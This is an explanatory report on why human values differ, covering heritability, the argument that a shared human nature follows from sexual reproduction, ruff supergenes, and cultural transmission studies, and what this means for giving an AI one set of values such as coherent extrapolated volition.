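# How much human values vary, what biology says about it, and what follows for giving an AI one set of values

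## What it means for human values to vary

People disagree about right and wrong, politics and what makes a life good. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have long argued about why. They debate whether all humans share one underlying nature, how much upbringing and culture shape what people care about, and how much of the difference between people is associated with differences in their genes. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made these questions practical, because anyone building a system to act on human values needs to know how far people share them.

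People can disagree about capital punishment for different reasons. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that 66% of US adults favor the death penalty for murderers and 32% oppose it, based on a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 people. A supporter and an opponent may both want fewer murders but disagree about whether executions deter them. Or they may agree on the facts, and both want murderers to get what they deserve and dread the execution of an innocent person, but one gives that dread more weight. One may also have a concern that the other lacks. Someone who feels that murder calls for death, whatever the effect on crime, will struggle to persuade someone who sees punishment purely as a way to prevent harm.

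Disagreement over the death penalty appears to be both factual and moral. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of administration of capital punishment by age, education, and race* (2026), 50% of supporters and 17% of opponents think that the death penalty deters serious crime, while 90% of supporters and 26% of opponents think that it is morally justified for a crime like murder. About half of supporters must therefore have a reason other than deterrence for favoring it. Opponents who think that it is morally justified may fear mistakes, since only 11% of all opponents think that there are adequate safeguards for the innocent. People who share a factual belief can also disagree about the policy, as do the 38% of Democrats who favor the death penalty and the 33% of Republicans who oppose it who believe that it deters.

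These figures don't show what causes what. A person who already favors executions may come to believe that they deter murder. A yes-or-no question also can't distinguish a weak concern for what criminals deserve from none. *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?* (Miske, Schweitzer and Horne, 2019) reports an experiment that gives slightly better evidence. In it, 405 online participants received one of two sets of arguments against the death penalty. One set consisted of statistics, such as that 88% of experts reject the idea that the penalty deters murder. The other consisted of arguments that the usual reasons for the penalty conflict with other things people believe. The statistics lowered support more, and the difference was larger on questions about deterrence, cost and the penalty in general than on questions about retribution. This is roughly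 what one would expect if support for the death penalty has a factual part, which evidence can change, and a moral part, which it changes less. However, the study had no group that read nothing, and it measured opinions right after the reading.

### Values and attitudes

Psychologists distinguish values from attitudes. Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals, such as security, independence and kindness, that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes an attitude as a like or dislike of anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism.

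In this report, a value is a lasting concern, such as the safety of others, that a person treats as worth pursuing for its own sake. An attitude, such as support for the death penalty, is a person's judgment for or against a particular thing, and it mixes values with factual beliefs.

The distinction matters because attitudes are much easier to observe than values but are an unreliable guide to them. Two people may both support the death penalty, one because she wants to prevent murders and the other because he wants retribution. People can also hold the same value and apply it differently, so two people who both put equality first could easily disagree about a hiring quota. Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked people in Brazil, India and the UK to describe situations in which equality matters. Some thought of treating all children alike, some of equal pay for women and men, and others of abolishing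 racism. It was rare for more than half of the participants in a country to give the same example.

Asking people for their reasons helps only up to a point. Many people who want wider access to abortion appeal to freedom, and many who don't want it appeal to the sanctity of life, but Hanel and colleagues note that people also use values to justify attitudes they already have. The way a question is asked also affects the answers. When Pew polled Americans about the death penalty in September 2019, 55% favored it by telephone and 65% in an online survey at almost the same time. A change in values is an unlikely explanation for a ten-point difference between surveys so close together.

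Schwartz adds that each person ranks values by importance, so what matters greatly to one person may matter little to another. On this view, most moral conflict comes from people giving different weights to concerns they share. We need measurements to tell whether this view is accurate, because the definition of a value doesn't settle it.

### Mechanisms, settings and results

People can be alike or different in their values and in the psychological machinery that produced them, so it helps to separate three levels. The lowest level is the mechanisms of the mind, such as whatever makes people angry when someone wrongs them, attached to their children, or quick to pick up the rules of their group. The middle level is the settings of those mechanisms, meaning how strongly each one responds and how much it takes to set it off. The top level is the values and attitudes a person ends up with.

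The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), suppose that all humans have the same complex mechanism for regulating aggression, but that genetic differences change the point at which it switches on. Some people would then have a "shorter fuse" than others. This would be a difference of degree, because people would differ only in the strength or threshold of a mechanism they all have. In a difference of design, one mind would have a mechanism that another lacks, or the parts would fit together differently.

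People with identical mechanisms and settings can still arrive at different values, because the mechanisms respond to the environment. All normally developed children have the capacity for language, but which language they speak depends on where they grow up. Something similar may hold for punishment. If two people are equally quick to anger, but one grows up where courts punish killers and the other where the victim's relatives are expected to do it, the same anger could strengthen respect for the law in the first and a sense of duty to take revenge in the second. Tooby and Cosmides separate a person's "innate psychology" from the "manifest psychology" that others can observe, and they expect the manifest kind to vary between individuals and cultures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Psychology* says that members of the wider school that grew up around their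 work claim the mechanisms are the same all over the world, but don't claim this for behavior or culture.

It is also risky to infer people's underlying psychology from their values. A hot-tempered person and a calm one may support the same prison sentence because they belong to the same church or read the same newspaper. And a person who seems to lack a concern may still have the mechanism behind it. The threshold for triggering it may be so high that the concern hardly ever shows, or nothing in the person's upbringing may have triggered it. If one person thinks murderers deserve to die and another has no sense that anyone deserves punishment, their values differ widely, but it does not follow that their minds have different designs.

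### Inherited and heritable

Much of the evidence about biology and values comes in the form of heritability figures, which readers often misunderstand. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences between people. The usual measure of variation is the variance: take each person's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Heritability*, where V_G is the variance due to genetic differences and V_P is the total variance in the trait,

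heritability = V_G / V_P

The result lies between 0 and 1. (This is broad-sense heritability. Narrow-sense heritability counts only the genetic effects that simply add up, and leaves out those that depend on combinations of gene variants.) In an invented example, people's scores on a scale of severity toward criminals have a variance of 100, of which 40 is associated with genetic differences and 60 with differences in environment. Heritability is 0.4. If schooling and news become more uniform and the environmental part falls from 60 to 20, heritability rises to 40/60, or about 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed.

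The essay *Heritability: Five Battles* explains heritability with a thought experiment. If everyone in the world had the same DNA, eye color would vary much less, height somewhat less, and native language just as much as now. Heritability in the world's population is therefore high for eye color, medium for height and zero for native language.

The definition of heritability does not cover how genes build a trait, so the everyday word "genetic" can mislead. Humans have two legs because of their genes, yet Tooby and Cosmides point out that leg number has a heritability of zero, since virtually everyone is born with two. The few people with fewer legs have mostly lost one through accident or illness, so hardly any of the small variation that exists goes with genetic differences, and the numerator of the fraction is close to zero. Leg number is inherited, in the sense that parents pass on the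 genes that build it, but it is not heritable. The same would be true of any mental mechanism that all humans share, so a low heritability for some moral capacity would not be evidence that it isn't part of human nature.

A trait can also be heritable without genes directly producing it. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996), the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of earrings. When only women in his country wore them, wearing an earring was highly heritable, because the difference between wearers and non-wearers went with a difference in chromosomes. That link came from custom, not from a gene for earrings, and heritability fell when the custom changed. A political attitude could be heritable in a similarly indirect way, for instance if a heritable temperament drew people toward one party in one country and toward its rival in another.

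So a heritability figure describes a population, not a person. Block quotes Charles Murray, co-author of a much-disputed book on intelligence, as saying that 60% heritability meant "60 percent of the IQ in any given person", which is a misreading. If a value had a heritability of 0.4, that would not mean each person owed 40% of it to their genes. High heritability also doesn't make a trait hard to change. Studies of white populations in the US and northern Europe put the heritability of IQ at around 60%. Yet Block reports that the average score of young Dutch men rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

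High heritability within groups does not show that a difference between them is genetic. Block retells an illustration by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. If someone plants a handful of ordinary, genetically mixed seed corn in uniformly good soil, all the variation in height among the plants will come from differences in their genes. The same will be true of a second handful from the same bag planted in uniformly poor soil. But the difference in average height between the two plots will come from the soil. In the same way, a value might be highly heritable within Sweden and within Nigeria even if the difference between the average Swede and the average Nigerian had no genetic cause.

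### Why the source of disagreement matters for AI

An AI system that acts on one set of values for everybody needs either people who agree or a rule for what to do when they don't. Such a rule is a form of aggregation, which means any procedure that turns many people's values into one ranking, goal or policy. How much disagreement the rule would have to resolve depends on where the disagreement comes from. If people mostly differ about facts, a system with better information could in principle serve them all. If they weigh shared concerns differently, any single ranking will suit some people better than others, though each can at least recognize what the others care about. If they lack one another's concerns, they may not be able to do even that. Some proposals depend heavily on which of these cases holds. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), for example, an AI would pursue what humanity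 would want if people knew more and thought longer, and would act only where those wishes agreed.

Researchers take three main positions on how deep differences in values go. Some, including Tooby and Cosmides, argue for a shared human nature. They hold that all humans have the same complex mental mechanisms, because such mechanisms depend on too many genes for their design to differ between people, and that people vary in how those mechanisms are set and in the experiences that have shaped them. Others stress developmental plasticity, the capacity of one genetic make-up to produce different minds in different environments. They hold that shared genes do not guarantee shared values, because what people care about takes shape as they develop. A third group stresses heritable difference. Based mainly on twin studies, they hold that part of the variation in moral and political values is associated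 with genetic differences, and so might persist even among people with the same upbringing.

The three explanations are easier to combine than the tone of the debate suggests. A universal mechanism can have a heritable threshold and still produce different values in different surroundings, which is consistent with the example of the short fuse. The conflict is over how much of human disagreement each one explains.

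## The case for a shared human nature

The best-known biological argument for a shared human nature relies more on how sexual reproduction works than on observations of people. In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides argued that a sexually reproducing species has no reliable way to pass on several complicated designs at once. They concluded that human minds can't come in many designs, even though no two people, apart from identical twins, have the same combination of gene variants.

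### Why a complicated design needs shared genes

The argument is about complex adaptations, which are traits that natural selection has built from many interdependent parts and many genes. Two examples are the eye and the female reproductive system, which includes the womb, the fallopian tubes, the tissues that make milk and the parts of the brain that respond to the relevant hormones. According to Tooby and Cosmides, building the reproductive system takes thousands of genes acting together, since no single gene could carry that many instructions.

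Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. A child gets half of each parent's genes, and chance largely decides which half. The shuffling makes no difference where both parents carry the same version of a gene, but where their versions differ, the child may get either. Suppose a mental mechanism had two designs, each needing its own set of 100 genes. The children of a person with one design and a person with the other would get a random mixture of the two sets, and the parts would not fit together. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) compare this to building a car engine from a mixture of Honda and Toyota parts.

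A design that needs many genes works reliably only if nearly everyone carries all of them. Genes that don't affect how the parts fit together can vary, just as the color of an engine's parts can vary without changing how it runs.

Human bodies match this description. Almost everyone has two lungs, a stomach and a pancreas, connected in the same way, although no two stomachs are exactly the same size or shape. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason to think evolution shaped the mind differently, since even a fairly simple mental program has many steps that depend on one another.

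They also drew on the AI research of their day, in which a program needed elaborate built-in procedures just to move half a dozen blocks around a small area. They concluded that the mind must contain many specialized mechanisms, most of them complex. This support is weaker now, because neural networks have learned to recognize objects and use language with little built-in knowledge of either, though language models are trained on far more words than a child ever hears. But a brain that learned in a similarly general way would still take many genes to build. The argument would then apply to the learning machinery, and people would share a way of acquiring concerns more than the concerns themselves.

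By the same argument, if one people had a complex mental mechanism that another lacked, many genes would have to be standard in the first and missing in the second. The genetic surveys that Tooby and Cosmides cite show nothing like this. About 85% of human genetic variation is between members of the same group, 8% is between tribes or nations within a traditionally defined race, and 7% is between races. Groups have mostly the same gene variants and differ mainly in how common each one is.

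### How quickly the odds fall

The AI theorist who proposed CEV has put numbers on the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, imagines a complex adaptation with six interdependent parts, each of which needs its own gene, and supposes that 10% of the population has each gene. If having one gene makes a person no more or less likely to have another, the chance of having all six is

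0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Nearly everyone who carries one of the genes lacks some of the others and gets no benefit from it, so natural selection does almost nothing to make it more common.

Even a person with all six genes can't reliably pass them on. If she has one copy of each and her partner has none, each child has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting any particular gene and a 1 in 64 chance of inheriting all six. If the child's partner also has none, a grandchild has a 1 in 4,096 chance of inheriting all six.

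The more genes a design needs, the more common each gene has to be for most people to have a working version. If a share p of people carries each of n genes, the share with the full set is pⁿ. For a design that needs 100 genes, if 90% of people carried each gene, fewer than 3 in 100,000 would have a working version. If 99% carried each gene, about 37% would have one. For 90% of people to have a working version, about 99.9% would have to carry each gene.

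Yudkowsky concludes that the brains of Einstein and a "village idiot" shared almost all of their design, unless a mutation had disabled part of the second brain. Einstein may have had an unusually good collection of small improvements to that design, but each of his children would have inherited only half of them on average.

### Must one gene become universal before the next can spread?

Evolution can add six genes one at a time instead of assembling them all at once. Yudkowsky says that if gene B depends on gene A, A has to become nearly universal before there is much selection for B. A reader who replied to the post disagreed, arguing that B can still spread if 20% of the population has A, provided that B does no harm in people who lack A. Selection for B would be only a fifth as strong as if everyone had A, but that may be enough.

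A simple model shows who is right. Suppose that B raises a carrier's number of surviving offspring by a fraction s if the carrier also has A, and by nothing otherwise. Suppose also that B always has a cost c, for example because it uses energy. If p is the share of people who have A, and people inherit the two genes independently, the average effect of B on its carriers is

p × s − c

B therefore spreads when p is greater than c/s. If s is 2% and c is 0.5%, more than 25% of people must have A. When 20% of people have A, B lowers its carriers' average number of offspring by 0.1% and selection removes it, but when 30% have A, B raises that number by 0.1% and selection favors it.

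So the objection is correct for two genes. A has to be common enough for B to spread, but it can be far from universal. If B does no harm, as the reader assumed, there is no minimum frequency for A, and with A at 20%, B has an average advantage of 0.4%. A small advantage makes B more likely to disappear by chance while it is rare. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a new mutation's chance of establishing itself is about twice its advantage, so B would succeed about 0.8% of the time, compared with 4% if everyone had A. But mutations recur, so over evolutionary time B would have many chances to establish itself.

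The objection is much weaker when a gene needs many partners. If B works only in people who have ten other genes, more than 25% of people must have all ten. If those genes are equally common, about 87% of people must have each one. With a hundred partners, the figure rises to nearly 99%. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore wrong about the first steps in building a complex adaptation but close to right about the later ones.

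The objection also changes how A and B spread more than it changes the result. As B becomes more common, people with A are more likely to have B too, which makes A more useful. Unless something holds one of them back, the two genes raise each other's frequency until nearly everyone has both. People may differ in whether they have the latest additions to a complex adaptation, but they should seldom differ in the bulk of it. Yudkowsky adds that later genes tend to keep earlier ones from changing. Once B, C and D depend on A, a mutation that would otherwise improve A may stop them from working. He uses this to explain why some of the genes that control human embryonic development have recognizable counterparts in fruit flies.

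The model gives a different result if selection holds A at 50%, perhaps because A is an advantage only while it is fairly rare. B then has an average advantage of 0.5% and keeps spreading until everyone carries it, although only the half with A can use it. The same could happen with many more genes that depend on A. There would eventually be two kinds of people with substantially different designs who differ in just one gene.

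### Differences the argument allows

A gene like A in the last example is a genetic switch, a single gene that determines which of two developmental programs runs when everyone carries both. Sex is the clearest human case. Both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and one gene on the Y chromosome starts male development. (Tooby and Cosmides identify it as the gene for the protein H-Y antigen, but geneticists have since shown that it is a different gene, SRY.) A man can therefore pass on to his daughter genes for building a womb, though his own body never used them. If each sex carried only the genes for its own organs, every child would inherit a useless mixture.

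It is less clear how many other genetic switches there might be. Yudkowsky treats sex as the only exception to the psychological unity of humankind, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction. When other designs compete, he argues, the better one should normally replace the other before both have had time to become complex. People who replied to his post pointed out that selection can preserve alternatives in other ways, for instance when each does better while it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides, more cautiously, accept that a genetic switch could select between two mental strategies. They expect this to be unusual, because a person who can respond to cues from the environment will usually choose better than one whose strategy was fixed at conception. When they wrote, they knew of no personality trait that researchers had shown to be one of several strategies kept in balance by selection.

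Traits that depend on a single gene are also free to vary, because reproduction has no combination of genes to break up. Examples are the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, which spread in cultures that drank milk, and the sickle cell gene, which protects against malaria. Tooby and Cosmides also think the best threshold for anger probably differed from place to place, so populations could differ slightly in such thresholds. In 1992 they called this kind of variation "thin films" on a universal structure.

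Most of the psychological differences that the argument allows are differences of degree, such as how easily a person gets angry. The aggression mechanism has a heritability of zero, as leg number does, but the threshold for triggering it is heritable. Reproduction doesn't destroy this kind of variation, because a gene that makes anger slightly easier to trigger will work with whatever versions of the other genes a child inherits. Many such genes can add up to a large difference. Tooby and Cosmides think most of this variation has no function of its own, and suspect that much of it is a side effect of selection for resistance to parasites.

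Phobias may work the same way. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that if two people have the same encounters with snakes and only one develops a phobia, both have the mechanism for fearing snakes, but it takes more to trigger it in one of them.

A trait can be heritable even when the psychological mechanism behind it is identical in everyone. Suppose all people are built to be aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed. Large, strong people will then be aggressive more often than small, weak ones, and since size and strength are partly heritable, aggressiveness will be too. Tooby and Cosmides call this "reactive heritability". So a twin study can find that a trait is heritable without showing that people differ genetically in the mechanism behind it.

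Differences of degree matter even when they leave the design unchanged. One reader replied to Yudkowsky's post that even if everyone has the capacity for pity, we can't infer from this how much a given person will feel, and some people seem to feel none. For anyone who depends on another person's mercy, how much pity that person feels matters more than the design they share.

### A bird with three kinds of male

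The strongest biological challenge to the argument comes from species in which reproduction fails to break up a set of genes. In the two-gene model, people inherit A and B independently. If the genes are instead so close together that offspring almost always inherit both or neither, everyone who has B also has A. B's average advantage is then the full 2% benefit minus the 0.5% disadvantage, however rare A is. A group of genes that offspring inherit together like this and that controls a complex trait is called a supergene.

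The ruff, a sandpiper, is a well-studied example. Its males come in three types. Independents usually have dark ornamental feathers and aggressively defend small courts where they display to females. *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection* (2019) puts them at 80–95% of males. Satellites have lighter feathers, defend no territory and display alongside Independents, partly cooperating with them. Faeders are small, look like females and don't display.

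According to the argument, genetic differences should not be able to produce types like these, which differ in body, hormones and behavior together. Yet *Genetic mapping of the female mimic morph locus in the ruff* (2013) describes earlier research in which the difference between Independents and Satellites was inherited as if a single gene controlled it. But a male's type depends on a stretch of chromosome 11 that is 4.5 million DNA letters long and contains up to 125 genes, according to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion* (2021). In Satellites and Faeders, one copy of this stretch is reversed. McGrath (2023), in *Unmasking the Supergene Beneath the Ruff's Mating Strategies*, explains that such a reversal, called an inversion, suppresses the usual exchange of genes between the two copies of a chromosome, so offspring inherit the whole set of traits together.

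The arrangement is also old. *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* (2022) dates the original inversion, which Faeders carry, to 3.8 million years ago. The Satellite version appeared about half a million years ago, when a rare exchange mixed the Faeder version with the ordinary one.

The ruff shows that Yudkowsky went too far in writing that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species are "necessarily universal". Still, the three types share most of their design. The inversion contains only a small fraction of the bird's genes, and some of those may not contribute to the differences. A Faeder's female-like appearance presumably relies on developmental programs that every ruff carries. In this respect the inversion resembles a genetic switch, but it can also contain many genes that differ between the types.

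Supergenes have drawbacks, which may help explain why they are not more common. Ruffs that inherit two inverted copies don't survive. In a captive population studied in *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* (2022), Faeder females laid fewer and smaller eggs than Independent females, and fewer of their young survived. The inversion probably persists because Faeder males do better than the average male. Genes that can't be reshuffled should also accumulate harmful mutations over time. However, McGrath reports that a study of the ruff found surprisingly few, so these mutations may be a weaker barrier to supergenes than biologists had thought.

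Tooby and Cosmides rejected the possibility of human supergenes in a footnote. They accepted that chance, inbreeding or selection could temporarily link a very small number of genes that work together. But complex adaptations need hundreds, and they argued that in long-lived animals such as humans, reshuffling eventually separates even neighboring genes. They wrote that nobody had observed a human supergene of even 20 interacting genes, and that they did not expect anyone to.

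They wrote this before anyone had sequenced the human genome, and part of their reasoning now looks weaker. Geneticists have since found large inversions that are common in humans, including one on chromosome 8 that is roughly as long as the ruff's, so the raw material for a supergene exists. But no one has shown that any inversion sorts people into distinct psychological types. The fact that nobody has noticed such types is weak evidence against them, because ornithologists had long been fascinated by the ruff but did not discover Faeders until 2006. Stronger evidence is that a single region with effects as large as the ruff's should stand out in modern genetic studies, which compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people, and no region outside the sex chromosomes has.

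### From shared mechanisms to shared values

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people share mental mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides claim a universal human nature only to the extent that the mind consists of complex adaptations. To conclude that people also share values, we must assume that what people would value after correcting their mistakes depends mainly on the mechanisms they share, not on the settings and experiences in which they differ. If this assumption is false, two people with the same mental design could want opposite things without either being mistaken.

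Yudkowsky gave a version of the premise in a series of posts on morality published in the weeks after his post on psychological unity. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that the word "right" stands for an enormous computation that nobody could write out in full. It takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them. On this view, her present moral opinions are only an estimate of the result, and she can get it wrong, just as she can get a long sum wrong.

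On this view, whether two people can resolve a moral disagreement depends on whether they are trying to answer the same question. Yudkowsky thinks they usually are if both are "neurologically intact", and he calls psychological unity the "obvious reason for hope" that their values overlap. He also points to shared intuitions about fairness and symmetry in moral arguments. For example, if three people find a pie, all three will think of giving each person a third. He is less sure about psychopaths than about other people, and he does not extend this hope to every possible mind. He thinks no moral argument would move an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible.

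*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) applies the idea to abortion, which a character named Bob considers wrong and another, Sally, does not. Yudkowsky lists ways in which Bob could be mistaken about what his own values imply. He might have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, or he might have settled on a definition of a person while confused about consciousness. His religious upbringing might also influence him even though he no longer thinks it should. Yudkowsky accepts that Bob and Sally could mean different things by "right" and so only seem to disagree, but he considers this an extreme thing to say about a fellow human.

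In the discussion below that post, he connected this to biology more directly. He wrote that if human values did fall into distinct kinds, he would expect the divisions to be between males and females, between children and adults, and between people with and without particular kinds of neurological damage, not between Muslims and Christians. The recombination argument permits almost exactly these differences of design. He was therefore assuming that people who share a design have no lasting differences in the values they would want to apply to everyone. When a reader asked how sure he was that most moral disagreements come from missing information, poor reasoning or defects, he replied that he didn't claim to be sure at all.

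The evidence he offers for the premise is thin. In *Interpersonal Morality* (2008), he bets that anyone who reads a morality tale from an entirely different culture can work out its intended moral, even without agreeing with it. This is some evidence that people have similar moral machinery, but not that they share values, since he allows that readers may disagree with the moral. One reply noted that people can also work out in detail what evolution "wants", although evolution has little in common with a human mind.

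Another reader, replying to *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, used an imaginary machine to show how the premise could fail. The machine makes as many copies as possible of whatever object it is given. If one such machine gets a paperclip and another gets a pencil, their goals will conflict permanently, although their design is identical. More information wouldn't resolve the conflict, since neither has made an error. The reader suggested that human morality may have similar blanks, which experience fills in, perhaps permanently.

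Tooby and Cosmides give some reason to expect such blanks. They argue that the more a trait affected survival and reproduction in the distant past, the more alike selection has made people in that trait. In their view, this is why people vary more in their taste in hats and their beliefs about gods than in their desire to keep breathing or to avoid pain. Parents' attachment to their children probably varies little, while opinions about the death penalty probably vary a good deal more.

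## The case for plasticity: one nature, many developed values

If experience fills in part of human morality, people with the same genes could grow up to value different things. This would be developmental plasticity, and it could work in two ways. Surroundings may trigger one of several responses that everyone could develop, which produces evoked culture. Or people may pick up values from one another and pass them on, which produces transmitted culture.

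*Evoked and transmitted culture models* (Hyafil and Baumard, 2022) uses language as the typical example of transmitted culture, since the best predictor of a person's language is her parents' language. Its example of evoked culture is family size. As Iran, South Korea and other countries grew richer, women went from having about six children to about two, whatever the local religion and moral norms. Most culture is a mixture of the two. For example, an evolved response may affect when people start looking for a partner, while local tradition shapes how they look for one.

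### Responses to the surroundings

A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on what she eats. Tooby and Cosmides use the ant to explain that the environment can affect an animal only in ways that its development allows. No diet will turn the ant into a dog, and guitar music won't affect her growth. In alligators, even sex usually depends on the temperature of the eggs.

Tooby and Cosmides expect most alternative human strategies to depend on such cues too. Being aggressive would help where passive people become victims, for example, and being peaceful would help where others punish aggression. But a person who only responded to the present situation would change whenever it did, while values tend to last.

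Some lasting differences between people may come from lasting situations. A woman who knows that her husband is having an affair may stay jealous while it continues. A lasting situation may also change how easily a mechanism responds. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a man who is less attractive than his wife will become jealous on weaker evidence than other men would. Her reassurances may not help, because over many generations such reassurances may have been poor evidence that a partner was faithful.

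Experience in early childhood may also set some psychological mechanisms for life. Tooby and Cosmides contrast a child born in a Yanomamö village in the Amazon, who could expect violent conflict for most of his life, with one born into relative peace among the !Kung San of southern Africa. A child's family is her first sample of the society she will live in. If they treat her violently, she may benefit from developing a readiness for violence. Tooby and Cosmides think this could explain why abused children are more likely than others to be aggressive as adults. But violent parents also set an example and pass on their genes, so the link alone doesn't show that early violence sets a mechanism for life.

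These examples concern jealousy and aggression more than moral values. Parasite stress theory holds that where infectious disease is common, people develop attitudes and values that keep them close to their own group and away from outsiders. Most of the evidence compares national averages, which could differ for many other reasons. According to *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic*, thinking about disease did not make people more hostile to foreigners. This is evidence against a quick response to disease, but not against a response that childhood conditions set for life.

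### Norms learned from other people

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson put more weight on learning. They argue that humans learn so much from each other that skills and rules accumulate over generations, until a group knows far more than any member could work out alone. Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing cyanide that some Amazonian peoples make safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it over several days. A cook who skipped some of the steps might notice nothing wrong for years, because the poison acts slowly. She is safer copying her elders exactly, even if nobody can explain the procedure. People who copy this readily will probably also copy rules about whom to marry, what to share and which offenses to punish.

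Boyd and Richerson showed mathematically how learning can drive two similar groups apart. Suppose that a share p of a group holds some norm, and that young people have a tendency, of strength D, to follow the majority. In each generation, p changes by

D × p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

Imagine two villages with the same genes and the same surroundings. At first, 60% of people in one village and 40% in the other think that daughters should inherit as much as sons. If D is 0.5, the shares after one generation are 62.4% and 37.6%. After eight generations they are about 91% and 9%. The villages now disagree strongly only because of a small difference in their starting shares.

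Surroundings can also affect what people teach. In an experiment reported in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), each group of participants left instructions for the next. When conditions in the task were stable, participants more often passed on procedures to follow, and when conditions varied, they tended to explain which outcomes were valuable and what caused them. If moral teaching works similarly, people may inherit fixed rules more often in a stable society and general aims more often in a changing one.

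### How to tell the two apart

Two societies may differ because they have different traditions or because they live in different conditions, and a single comparison won't show which. Hyafil and Baumard therefore model how a trait changes over time. Without the terms for chance and the influence of neighboring regions, their equation for continuous traits comes down to

rate of change of T = λE − ρT

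Here T is the strength of a value in a society, E describes local conditions, λ measures how strongly those conditions affect the value, and ρ measures how quickly the society loses what it has inherited.

Suppose a long war has made people distrust strangers, and then it ends, so E falls to zero. If ρ is 0.5 per year, less than 1% of the extra distrust is left after ten years. If ρ is 0.01, about 90% is left after ten years and 37% after a century. A mainly evoked value should therefore follow present conditions, while a mainly transmitted one should outlast the conditions that produced it. Hyafil and Baumard tested their method on artificial data, and it estimated these quantities reliably.

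An experiment can separate the two influences by moving people. In *When the City Speaks*, participants received directions in one of two city environments, "Manhattan" or "Barcelona". The wording they received influenced the wording they used later, even after they switched cities. The study measured wording rather than values, but migration moves people in a similar way. Migrants who keep their old values don't settle the question, because childhood conditions may have set those values for life. Their children are a better test because they grow up in the new country, though partly in surroundings their parents create.

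### Fairness in fifteen small societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another, usually a stranger. If the second player accepts, both get their shares, but if she refuses, neither gets anything. Students in rich countries usually offer 40% to 50%, and they often refuse offers below 20%. In the 1990s, Henrich found that Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average and hardly ever refused offers, even low ones.

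Henrich, Boyd and other anthropologists and economists then compared 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga to 58% in Lamalera, a whale-hunting village in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half. The team pointed out that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver.

Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. In the team's 2005 report, these two factors accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between groups, though this estimate is rough because the study covered only 15 societies. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what a person offered.

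A player may also make a generous offer only because she fears a refusal. In later studies, published in 2010, Henrich and his colleagues therefore included a game in which the other player can't refuse. People in societies with more market trade still gave more.

Markets could bring out fairness toward strangers, or people who trade could teach it to their children. One example from Kenya suggests that learned customs play a part. When Orma herders played a related game, in which each player could add money to a common fund, they called it the *harambee* game, after the Kenyan custom of collecting money for schools and other local projects. They seem to have recognized a situation they already had a rule for.

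### Medieval marriage rules

In 2019 Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and two colleagues argued that some present-day differences in values go back to medieval rules about marriage. From about the sixth century, the Western Church banned marriages between cousins, and it eventually extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also opposed other customs that held clans together. The researchers hypothesized that people who could no longer rely on a clan had to deal more with strangers, and so came to value independence and fair treatment of outsiders.

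To test this, the team estimated how long each population had lived under the Western Church before 1500. They also scored the strength of traditional family ties, using customs such as cousin marriage, polygamy and living with extended family. They compared both with about two dozen psychological measures, drawn from sources including values surveys, trust experiments and the unpaid parking tickets of diplomats in New York.

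Longer exposure to the Church was associated with weaker family ties, and both were associated with more individualism, less conformity and more trust in strangers. Similar patterns appeared across regions of Europe and among the children of immigrants. Children who had grown up in the same country differed in these traits according to how strong family ties were in the places their parents came from.

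The study gives strong evidence that these differences have a long history, but weaker evidence that the Church caused them. The areas that spent longest under the Western Church also share other history, such as the growth of towns and universities. Neighboring regions also influence one another, so hundreds of regions aren't hundreds of independent tests.

### Migrants and their children

European surveys test more directly whether people's values persist after they move to a new country. Luttmer and Singhal (2011) studied immigrants' support for redistributing income, measured on a five-point scale, across 32 countries. They compared migrants living in the same country and adjusted for income, education and similar factors. A migrant's support was 0.34 points higher for each extra point of average support in their country of birth. This effect was about as large as that of household income.

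Luttmer and Singhal found a strong effect even among migrants who had lived in their new country for more than 20 years, which suggests that the cause isn't just slowness to learn how the country works. Migrants from countries with high support for redistribution were also more likely to vote for parties that favored it, so the difference was not just in how they answered surveys. Among people born in the new country to an immigrant parent, the effect was two-thirds as large, or about 0.23 points. This fits transmission within families better than a response to present conditions, though children inherit genes as well as opinions from their parents.

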